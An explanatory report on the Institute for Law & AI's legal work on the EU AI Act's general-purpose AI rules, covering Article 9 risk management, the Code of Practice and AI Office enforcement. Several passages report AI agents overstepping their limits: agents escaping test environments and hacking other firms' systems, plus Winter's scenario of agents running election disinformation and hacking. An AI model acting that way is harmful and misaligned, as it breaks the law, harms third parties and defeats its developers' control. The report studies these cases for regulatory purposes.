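# The Institute for Law & AI's work on the EU AI Act and general-purpose AI rules

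## The organisation and the EU rules it studies

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is an independent research organisation that studies the law of artificial intelligence and advises governments on it. It works mainly from Washington, DC, and Cambridge, England. One of its three research teams deals with European Union law. That team works mostly on Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, usually called the AI Act, and particularly on its rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These are models, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products.

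### From legal priorities to AI

LawAI started at Harvard Law School as the Legal Priorities Project. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* says that Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched the project in 2019 with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. The *Institute for Law and AI* entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives 2020 as the founding year and traces the idea to an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in 2018. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The conversations probably came first and the formal organisation later.

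The old name described the founders' plan, which was to find out which legal questions matter most and then work on those. They looked at pandemic preparedness and the design of institutions, among other things, before they settled on AI as the highest priority and dropped the rest. The EA Forum entry, last edited in August 2024 and already under the new name, describes the aim as legal research to mitigate existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. LawAI now describes its mission as promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law". The earlier concern with existential risk still helps to explain why the EU team works on the part of the AI Act that deals with large-scale harm from the most capable models.

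Winter directs the organisation and is an assistant professor of law and AI at the University of Cambridge. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, the core team grew from 20 to 28 people that year and the organisation spent $5.1 million, about 71% of it on staff. Foundations and individual donors fund LawAI. The US Law and Policy team works on American legislation and in 2025 briefed congressional staff on a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Legal Frontiers develops longer-range ideas, chiefly "law-following AI", the proposal that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal actions. This report mainly concerns the EU Law team, led by interim director Emily Gillett, although Winter and the Legal Frontiers researchers have also contributed to the European work.

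LawAI also has close ties to the regulator whose law it interprets. Winter gave legal advice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises GPAI models. Two former LawAI research scholars went to work there in 2025, and at the time of the annual report, two more and a former summer fellow were due to follow in 2026. LawAI rightly counts these appointments as a success of its training programmes. They also mean that its people know the AI Office's thinking unusually well, and that agreement between the two is not fully independent.

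The AI Act has 113 articles, but LawAI's EU team concentrates on Chapter V, which contains the GPAI rules in Articles 51 to 56, and on the parts of Chapters IX and XII that let the Commission enforce them. In the annual report, Gillett explains this focus by the potential for harm, the novelty of the technology and the resulting uncertainty of the rules. Much of Chapter V gets its practical content from codes, guidelines and standards whose own legal force is debatable. Another reason for the focus is that LawAI thinks the AI Act has a chance of setting a global standard, as EU data protection law did when other jurisdictions copied it, which lawyers call the "Brussels effect".

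### Uses and models

The AI Act regulates dangerous uses of AI in one place and general-purpose models in another, and newcomers often run the two together.

A high-risk AI system is one built for a use that the Act lists as dangerous, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or law enforcement, or one that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Chapter III sets the requirements for these systems, including the Article 9 duty to run a risk management process. A GPAI model has no such fixed use. Suppose a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants, built on another company's language model. The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system and is responsible for the tool under Chapter III. The company that developed the language model is the provider of a GPAI model and is responsible for the model under Chapter V, whatever customers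 use it for. In both cases, the provider is whoever develops the system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based.

The distinction became more important in 2026, when the EU amended the Act to postpone the main high-risk duties but not the GPAI duties. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to systems tied to regulated products. The regulation did not change Articles 51 to 55, the article on fines for GPAI providers, or the dates on which the GPAI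 duties begin. The law firm Steptoe advises clients that the amendments neither suspend nor defer the obligations for GPAI models.

The amendments did make the supervision of models and AI systems less separate. The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. Since July 2026, however, the Commission's AI Office has also been solely responsible for supervising many systems that a company builds on its own model, or on the model of another firm in the same group, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. If a developer sells both a model and a chatbot built on it, the AI Office will therefore often supervise both, under different rules.

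### Two tiers of duties

Within Chapter V, every GPAI provider has a basic set of duties, and providers of the most capable models have more. The basic set is in Article 53. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must:

- draw up technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
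- give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting the opt-outs by which rights holders keep their works out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

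The first two duties do not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence if its provider publishes the weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work), the architecture and information on use. The duties to have a copyright policy and a training summary still apply. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, with an exception for open-source models.

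The first tier's duties are mostly paperwork. Under the second tier, providers of GPAI models "with systemic risk" must address the dangers their models pose. The European Commission explains systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The legal definition is more complex and sets three conditions. First, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced GPAI models. Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies and products that depend on the model.

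Article 55 adds four duties for these models. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also, in the wording of RGPD's *Article 55*, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks that stem from the model's development as well as its sale or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. Finally, it must keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against attack. The open-source exception does not apply to systemic-risk models, so a company that gives away the weights of one must still provide the full documentation and meet all four additional duties.

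A model can enter the stricter class in two ways, according to *Article 51* in the online edition of the Act maintained by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. The model may have high-impact capabilities, which evaluators establish with technical tools and benchmarks. Or the Commission may decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to these, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

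The first route would be slow if someone had to prove a model's high-impact capabilities each time, so Article 51 presumes them once the cumulative computation used for training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a computer. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would then take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Training it on twice as much text would put it well above. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, so the duty can arise before training has finished. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model does not present systemic risks.

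Because the 10^25 threshold is fixed, the presumption will cover models far behind the most advanced ones as hardware gets cheaper. The Act therefore requires the European Commission to update the thresholds when necessary. The 2026 amendments left the figure unchanged, though the Commission describes it as "currently under review".

### The code, the guidelines and the standards

A phrase like "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is too general for an engineer to act on. Three kinds of document are supposed to help, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

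Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they meet their duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI providers, and its Safety and Security chapter is only for those with systemic-risk models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signing is useful evidence of compliance, but according to the preamble of the 2026 amending regulation, codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

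The amendments removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act. Instead, the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Article 53 still refers to an "approved code of practice", which the legislators evidently did not update. Their intention is fairly clear from the preamble, which lets providers rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

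The Commission guidelines, also of July 2025, cover who has these duties and when. They give the Commission's view of what counts as a GPAI model (as a rough indicator, more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language), who counts as its provider, and what it means to place a model on the market. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, they also address companies that fine-tune someone else's model, which do not automatically take on all of a provider's duties. The guidelines do not bind anyone outside the Commission, and the Court of Justice of the EU may read the Act differently, but they matter because the Commission enforces these duties. For instance, the Commission announced in them that it will focus on checking whether companies that have signed an adequate code keep to it.

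Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request, have the strongest effect of the three. A provider who follows one gets a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers, so anyone who alleges a breach has to overcome that presumption. Under the Act, the code is a stopgap until such a standard is published.

### Dates, powers and fines

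The GPAI duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute gives an overview of its enforcement powers. The Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request that a provider comply or reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply, but they get no extra time for new ones.

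The maximum fine for a GPAI provider is 3% of its annual worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently breached the relevant provisions of the Act, ignored a request for information or answered it misleadingly, refused access for an evaluation, or failed to carry out a measure the Commission had requested.

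The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. In October, Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) followed up that story in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which described an AI Office investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' agents had hacked other firms, and noted that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Such questions of interpretation were academic in 2025, but they can now determine whether a company owes a fine.

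### LawAI's EU work by date

- **2023:** Jonas Schuett publishes a journal article on Article 9, the Act's risk management provision, while the Act is still a proposal.
- **June to October 2025:** LawAI runs a summer research fellowship on EU law and the AI Act, with a week in Cambridge in August.
- **July 2025:** The Code of Practice appears; Winter had advised the AI Office on the law behind its Safety and Security chapter.
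- **17 July 2025:** Winter makes recommendations to a special committee of the European Parliament on AI agents and the AI Office.
- **2025:** LawAI holds the Cambridge Forum on Law and AI, a four-day meeting on the EU's AI laws.
- **Second half of 2025:** The EU team and a dozen outside contributors work on a legal commentary on the GPAI rules.
- **April 2026:** LawAI and the University of Cambridge launch the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law.

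## An early reading of the Act's risk management article

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to find the risks their systems pose and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) went through a draft of this article almost phrase by phrase and found little earlier literature on it. The preprint appeared in December 2022, and the European Journal of Risk Regulation later published a revised version. Jonas Schuett was then a research affiliate of the Legal Priorities Project, as LawAI was called at the time, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and a doctoral candidate in law at Goethe University Frankfurt. He thanks Christoph Winter, among many others, for comments. The views in the paper are Schuett's own, not LawAI's.

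Schuett worked from the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and from amendments that the Council (the member states' governments) and the Parliament were considering, and did not expect Article 9 to change much, because its requirements were vague and hardly anyone was arguing about them. That forecast was about half right, since the steps of the process stayed but the legislators narrowed several of the duties.

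### Purpose and scope

Schuett reads Article 9 as a backup to the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. A system can meet all of those and still be dangerous, so Article 9 requires providers to look for the remaining risks. Schuett expected harmonised standards to supply most of the detail. Until they exist, providers can use international frameworks as a rough guide, though these give no presumption of conformity.

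The draft's stated aims were a working internal market and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Schuett found it unclear whether Article 9 also protects individuals. This matters because in some member states, including Germany, an injured person can claim damages more easily if the rule the company broke is meant to protect people like them. The draft's preamble supports the view that Article 9 protects individuals, since it mentions risks to users and affected persons. But a duty to run an internal process affects those people only indirectly.

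Article 9 does not specify who must comply, but Article 16 puts the duty on the provider of the high-risk system. Schuett advises providers to voluntarily extend their risk management system to their lower-risk AI systems, since most of its cost is fixed.

### The steps, applied to a hiring tool

The software firm from the previous section, whose tool ranks job applicants by their CVs, must run the process because recruitment is one of the Act's listed uses. The draft defined few of its terms, and Schuett borrows most definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards that describes a very similar process. Risk, for instance, is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the adopted Act defines it in almost the same way.

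The firm must identify "known" and "foreseeable" risks. Schuett considers a risk known if the harm has happened before or is certain to happen, and the firm could have found this out with reasonable effort. The firm could not plead ignorance, for example, if a public incident database had an entry on a rival's tool that marked down women's CVs. A risk is foreseeable if it has not yet caused harm but can already be identified. How long the firm must search for such risks is harder to say. Schuett's rule of thumb is that the effort should grow with the potential harm, so a provider could hardly ever call a catastrophe unforeseeable. This is sensible, but the firm still cannot tell from it whether checking for bias by sex and age is enough, or whether it must also check for bias against people with foreign degrees.

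The firm then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, both in the tool's intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain rank without reading their CVs. The firm must also evaluate risks that come to light after the tool is on sale. Suppose its tests show that the tool shortlists 30% of men but only 24% of equally qualified women. If 5,000 such women apply, about 300 fewer are shortlisted than would be at the men's rate. The firm has to decide how serious that harm is, and the law provides no unit for measuring it.

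The measures for reducing risks come in a fixed order. The firm must first try to remove the risk through design, perhaps by retraining the model. If some risk remains, it adds controls, such as a warning when a shortlist is lopsided. It also gives employers information and, where appropriate, training. The firm then assesses the risk again and repeats the cycle until the remaining risk is acceptable. Schuett concludes that if no measure achieves this, the firm must stop developing the tool and keep it off the market. The draft did not say this explicitly, but it seems to follow from the process. Schuett thinks the firm must complete the cycle at least once during development and once before release.

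The firm must test the tool before selling it, against metrics and probability thresholds that suit its purpose. The test data should resemble the intended use, because a model trained on applicants for office jobs may do badly with nurses. The firm chooses the metrics. It could compare the shares of men and women shortlisted, or the rates at which the tool overlooks good candidates of each sex, and a tool can pass one test and fail the other. Schuett saw no general answer to which metrics to use, because no best practices existed. The firm may pay someone else to do the testing but remains responsible for it.

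To test for ethnic bias, the firm may need data on ethnicity, which EU law protects as sensitive. In 2026 the European Union added Article 4a to the Act, which widens an earlier permission to process such data to detect and correct bias. The firm may do so only where strictly necessary and where synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and it must delete the data afterwards. Article 4a does not limit how much ethnic bias may remain.

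### How much risk may remain

Suppose retraining cuts the gap from six percentage points to two, so that about 100 of the 5,000 women still lose a place. Schuett's test for whether the remaining risk is acceptable changed between the two versions of the article. In the preprint, acceptable risk depends on society's current values, interpreted in light of the Act's protective aims, and providers may also consider their own appetite for risk. In the journal version, providers weigh risks against benefits. A risk is generally acceptable if the benefits clearly outweigh it, but the Act's aims limit how much risk a provider can accept, whatever its own appetite. The provider must also have taken all the required reduction measures. Schuett concedes that neither the Act nor the research literature specifies where to set the threshold, and calls for urgent guidance.

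Under the later test, the firm could argue that its tool is still fairer than a tired recruiter with 500 CVs to read. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that the Act allows this argument. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu who wrote the article with support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, criticises the Act for considering the harms of AI systems without their benefits. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, by contrast, expressly lets a manufacturer accept certain risks if the benefits outweigh them. This counts against Schuett's later test, because the legislators had a model for such a clause and did not put one in Article 9. But Ebers does not think that providers must aim for zero risk. He argues that the principle of proportionality in the EU treaties requires the authorities to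 strike a balance when they apply the Act. Schuett and Ebers want much the same outcome and differ mainly on whether the text already provides for it.

Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, proposes another standard, "as low as reasonably practicable", which comes from safety regulation. It requires a provider to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the firm could close the last two points by training a separate model for each occupation, at three times the cost, this standard might excuse it from doing so. But the adopted Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks by design "in as far as technically feasible", and training more models is feasible. Read literally, that phrase has no exception for cost. Teichmann also points out that the Act has no numeric thresholds for acceptable bias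 or intrusion into privacy, so the firm must choose its own under any of these readings.

Ebers objects that one cannot grade violations of fundamental rights from trivial to serious, as one can other risks, because an act is either lawful or unlawful. This seems right in the hiring case. If the remaining gap amounts to unlawful discrimination, the firm cannot make it lawful by judging the risk acceptable.

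### Enforcement and the new dates

The draft allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher; the adopted Act lowered this to €15 million or 3%. Schuett expected actual fines to be far smaller, as they have mostly been under EU data protection law. An employer who bought a faulty hiring tool might also sue under the contract, and a rejected applicant might sue for damages, though in some countries that depends on whether Article 9 protects individuals, which is unsettled. A company that has paid a fine might try to recover the money from the manager responsible. The Act itself sets no criminal penalties for breaching Article 9, but Schuett notes that a missing risk management system could count as negligence under national criminal law.

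None of this applies to the hiring tool yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed the duties for employment systems, among others, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review notes. The amendments also clarified an exemption for systems already on sale. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays the same. A firm that launches its tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes it could therefore keep selling it to private employers without ever having to comply with Article 9. The exemption may not last long for software that developers update constantly.

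### What the legislators changed

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page differs from the 2021 draft in several ways that affect Schuett's reading.

| Matter | 2021 draft | Adopted Article 9 | Effect on Schuett's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | "Known and foreseeable" | "Known and the reasonably foreseeable", and only those to health, safety or fundamental rights | The rule of thumb on effort still helps, within a limit of reasonableness |
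| Risks covered | No general limit to what the provider can fix | Only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information | The duty is narrower than Schuett described |
| Reduction by design | "As far as possible" | "In as far as technically feasible" | The order of measures survives |
| Remaining risk | Must be "judged acceptable" | Must be "judged to be acceptable" | The gap that Schuett identified is still there |
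| Test metrics | "Preliminarily defined" | "Prior defined" | Schuett took the old wording as a sign that metrics were provisional; the new wording only requires the provider to set them beforehand |
| Existing risk procedures | Special rule for credit institutions | Any provider with risk management duties under other EU law may combine the two | The rule is broader |

The adopted text also has a new ambiguity about misuse. Providers must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but the step on adopting measures refers only to risks identified in the tool's intended use. The firm might argue that it has to study what happens when employers reject applicants without reading their applications, but need not do anything about it. This argument is probably wrong, because a later paragraph requires providers to reduce all the risks they have identified and evaluated. An older ambiguity also remains.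 The first step still includes the word "analysis", which Schuett had suggested deleting because risk analysis normally includes estimation, which is part of the second step.

Schuett also proposed three additions, either to Article 9 or to the standards under it. The first was a passage on how a company should organise risk management internally. The second was a duty to check whether the risk management system works, most obviously through an internal audit. The third was a statement that the process must reduce risks to individuals, groups and society, not just to the provider. The legislators adopted none of them outright. The adopted article's reference to health, safety and fundamental rights partly covers the third proposal. The article also requires "regular systematic review", but not by anyone independent.

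### Listed uses and model capabilities

Ebers also objects more broadly to how the Act decides which systems fall under Article 9. It relies mostly on a list of uses rather than the danger of the particular system. A tool that detects duplicate records can fall within a listed area, and its provider must then document why it qualifies for an exemption. Meanwhile, a care robot that talks with elderly people may escape the high-risk duties. Ebers concludes that providers mainly mitigate risks that legislators have already assessed. That understates how much assessment Article 9 requires, as the hiring example shows. But Ebers is right that even a perfect assessment under Article 9 cannot extend the duty to a dangerous system that isn't listed.

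Article 55 covers GPAI models with systemic risk and has a different trigger, the model's capabilities, which the Act presumes from the model's training compute. In 2022 the Council wanted to extend Article 9 itself to general-purpose systems, and Schuett called the matter highly disputed and left it open. Extending it is difficult because Article 9 depends on an intended purpose. The hiring firm can list its tool's users, its likely misuses and the people it might harm, but the company that built the underlying language model cannot do this for every product others build with it. Article 55 instead requires that company to assess and mitigate harms on the scale of the whole Union, which would not normally include one employer's skewed shortlist.

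Ebers regards Article 55 as even further from risk-based regulation than the rules on high-risk systems. The Act defines a systemic risk by its impact on the market or society, and Ebers argues that nobody can quantify this as the probability of a particular harm. Ebers also criticises the compute threshold, because risk also depends on a model's design, data and use, and smaller models can be just as risky. Ebers attributes the level of the threshold partly to lobbying by France and Germany to keep the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it. These are good objections to compute as a measure of danger, but they are weaker against having a separate rule for models, because a list of uses would miss a model whose capabilities are dangerous in many uses at once.

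Article 55 was always due to apply a year before Article 9, and the postponement has widened the gap. The Commission can already enforce Article 55, while no provider has to comply with Article 9 before December 2027. Developers of the most capable models will therefore be the first who must defend their decisions about how much risk may remain. Article 55 does not give them even the loose standard in Article 9, that the remaining risk be "acceptable".

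## Advice on the Code of Practice and the powers of the AI Office

A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice promises to decide, before it releases a model with systemic risk, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and to explain its reasoning to the AI Office. Article 55 does not include this step. Christoph Winter, LawAI's director, gave the AI Office legal advice on the chapter while independent experts were drafting it.

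### Who wrote the Code

Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes of practice. It appointed 13 outside experts to write this one and to lead four working groups, on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* calls them "independent industry specialists", although most were academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards. Nearly a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups took part. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and finished the Code on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. The Commission judged the Code adequate on 1 August, the day before the GPAI duties began to apply.

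The transparency and copyright chapters mostly turn the paperwork duties of Article 53 into forms and policies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories fill in a standard Model Documentation Form, covering topics such as training data, computation and energy use, and keep it for at least ten years. The Safety and Security chapter is much longer and was more contentious.

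Winter was not one of the chairs. LawAI describes the work as "a unique legal advisory role" for the AI Office on the drafting of this chapter, but does not credit Winter with any passage or say which questions Winter answered. The chapter is therefore not a LawAI publication, and it is uncertain how much Winter shaped it.

One passage resembles LawAI's own work. The chapter lists "lawlessness" among the model tendencies that can contribute to systemic risk, meaning that a model acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in its position would have. Winter and three co-authors developed almost the same idea in a 2025 article on law-following AI. LawAI could plausibly have had some influence on the passage, but hundreds of other people commented on the drafts, and any of them could have proposed the idea.

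LawAI's annual report lists no response to a Commission consultation among its EU work for 2025, though it describes comments LawAI submitted on a draft policy report in California.

### From safety framework to incident report

A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter writes a safety framework, which sets out how it will test its models, what results would worry it, what it would do then, and who is responsible. It sends the framework to the AI Office and reviews it at least once a year. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats these frameworks as the Code's version of the safety policies that some companies already had under various names.

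It then identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; harmful manipulation of people; and cyberattacks, which are the obvious concern for this model. It must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

To analyse that risk, the developer tests how well the model can break into realistic computer systems. The tests must try to bring out everything the model can do, since a test that misses some of its abilities would make it look safer than it is. The developer also works out how an attacker might use the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must normally involve independent evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

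Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter calls for the developer to define tiers of risk in advance, mainly by capability. Here, the model might reach the first tier if it can find known types of flaw in ordinary programs, and the second if it can break into well-defended systems without human help. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must lie beyond what the model can do, and the developer must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is too high, the developer has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or else withhold or withdraw it.

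The Code's process is close to Schuett's reading of Article 9, in which a provider also repeats the risk management cycle or keeps the product off the market. The Code describes the method in more detail but has the same gap, because the company still decides how much risk is acceptable. The main improvement is that the company must justify that decision in writing to a regulator.

The safeguards might include refusing certain requests, monitoring accounts for signs of an attack, or giving the model only to vetted security firms at first. The developer also has to protect the model's weights against theft by outsiders and its own staff. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the chapter calls for clear responsibilities and, where appropriate, oversight by senior management.

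The developer puts the results in a model report and sends it to the AI Office before placing the model on the market. The chapter allows a short delay in some cases if the developer sends an interim report. The AI Office does not have to approve the model, so the developer can release it before the Office has finished reading the report.

After release, the developer must send a first report within two days of learning that the model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. For a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights, the deadline is five days. For GPAI models, these deadlines come from the Code, although BCLP attributes them to the Act. Article 55 of the Act only requires a report "without undue delay".

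### What a signature is worth

The Commission presents the Code as a clarification of the law, and business advisers largely agree. Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, for instance, describes it as a "simple and transparent" way to help demonstrate compliance. LawAI shares this view, though its annual report is inconsistent about the Code's status. Winter's introduction calls it a "comprehensive legal framework", while the EU team's pages accurately call it a "voluntary guidance framework".

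Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. CCIA Europe complained that the burden was disproportionate and that signatories were worse off than companies that stayed out. Most other large Western developers had signed by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

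Some civil society groups thought the Code was too weak. The Future Society, a nonprofit that took part in the drafting, argued that late lobbying by large companies had weakened the text. It objected that the AI Office might not get crucial information until a model was on the market, that whistleblowers had too little protection, and that companies kept too much control over which risks they assessed and what limits they set.

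All three positions depend partly on the legal effect of signing the Code, which is smaller than either set of critics tends to assume. Signing does not change a signatory's duties under the Act, and as Deloitte notes, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine, but Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

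Suppose a developer that has signed the Code and one that has not each suffer a serious cybersecurity breach and report it after eight days. The signatory has missed its five-day deadline under the Code, but in both cases the Commission would have to show that eight days was an undue delay under Article 55. That would probably be easier against the signatory, which had accepted that five days was feasible. But the Commission could also point out to the non-signatory that most of its competitors had accepted the same deadline.

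Meta's objection is therefore legally weak, because the Commission cannot fine a company merely for falling short of the Code where the Code goes further than the Act. The objection is stronger in practice. In its guidelines, the Commission warns that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and model access, and suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's. Mätzler reports that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed up or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, the Code has become the standard even for companies that rejected it. The same evidence counts against CCIA Europe's claim that signatories are worse off.

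The civil society objection has the opposite problem. A weak passage in the Code does not weaken Article 55, so a company could follow the Code and still breach the Act. But the Commission has announced that it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the Code, so it will seldom find breaches by companies that do. The complaint about timing is only partly right, since the report is normally due before release, but a report that arrives the day before gives the regulator little time to prevent harm.

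The claim that the Code clarifies the law holds up best, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the Code makes the law certain. Developers can learn from the Code what the AI Office will probably expect, but not whether the Court of Justice will agree.

### Winter's recommendations to Parliament

On 17 July 2025, a week after the Code appeared, Winter spoke to the European Parliament's special committee on the European Democracy Shield, which deals with threats to democracy such as foreign interference. LawAI published the transcript as *Christoph Winter’s remarks to the European Parliament on AI Agents and Democracy* (2025). Winter began with Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a fake audio recording of a candidate discussing vote-buying spread 48 hours before the polls opened. He said AI agents, which can carry out tasks on the internet like skilled workers, might soon run whole campaigns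 like this while also hacking electoral systems. He made two proposals in response.

The first was to require agents to follow the law by design. An agent would refuse any action that would be illegal for a human in the same position, such as blackmailing an official, even if its user ordered it. Winter gave three reasons. Laws have a democratic legitimacy that a company's rules for its model lack. If a parliament changed the law, the agents' behaviour would change too. And agents that obey any order would let an aspiring autocrat do without the human officials and soldiers who might refuse.

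The second and third reasons conflict somewhat. If agents automatically adapt to new laws, they will also adapt to the laws of a government that has taken control of the legislature. They would still hinder someone seizing power illegally, which may be the more urgent danger, but would do little against an autocrat who changes the law first.

Winter also conceded that a law-following agent could still produce harmful persuasion, because much of it is legal, and that nobody could yet reliably measure how lawless a model is, although the Code already treats lawlessness as a source of systemic risk. The measurement problem is more serious, because a regulator needs a way to test for compliance before it can enforce a requirement.

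In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Unauthorised access to a computer system is a crime throughout the EU, so a law-following agent should have refused. The incidents are a good argument for Winter's aim, but also a reason to doubt that it is achievable, since the developers had failed to keep the agents within the companies' own limits.

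The second proposal was to give the AI Office many more technical, policy and legal staff. Companies assess their own models under the Code, so the Office needs people who can tell when an assessment has left something out. According to LawAI's transcript, Winter argued that each gap the regulator finds also helps it understand the next model. To illustrate the shortage, Winter said that the AI Office operated on less than the €190 million package Meta had reportedly offered one AI researcher.

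The comparison doesn't show how much money the Office needs. A package of that size probably covers several years, while the Office's budget is annual, and a regulator can review safety reports competently without outbidding Meta for staff. The number of staff is more informative. In Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, puts the total at more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. Most of that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.

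The Office began enforcement by questioning more than 30 providers. Even if the safety unit did nothing else, it would have little more than one person per provider. The EU seems to have accepted that the Office needs enough resources. According to the European Parliament's summary, the 2026 amendments require the Commission to give the Office adequate staff, money and technical resources. The Commission decides what counts as adequate. Some of the Office's recruits are former LawAI scholars.

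In November 2026, three civil society groups, including The Future Society, sent EU leaders an open letter that made much the same case as Winter. Uuk (2026) summarises the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signatories, including two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

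### Enforcement since August 2026

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the first formal requests for information went to more than 30 providers in late August. The requests had two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. Most recipients were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request.

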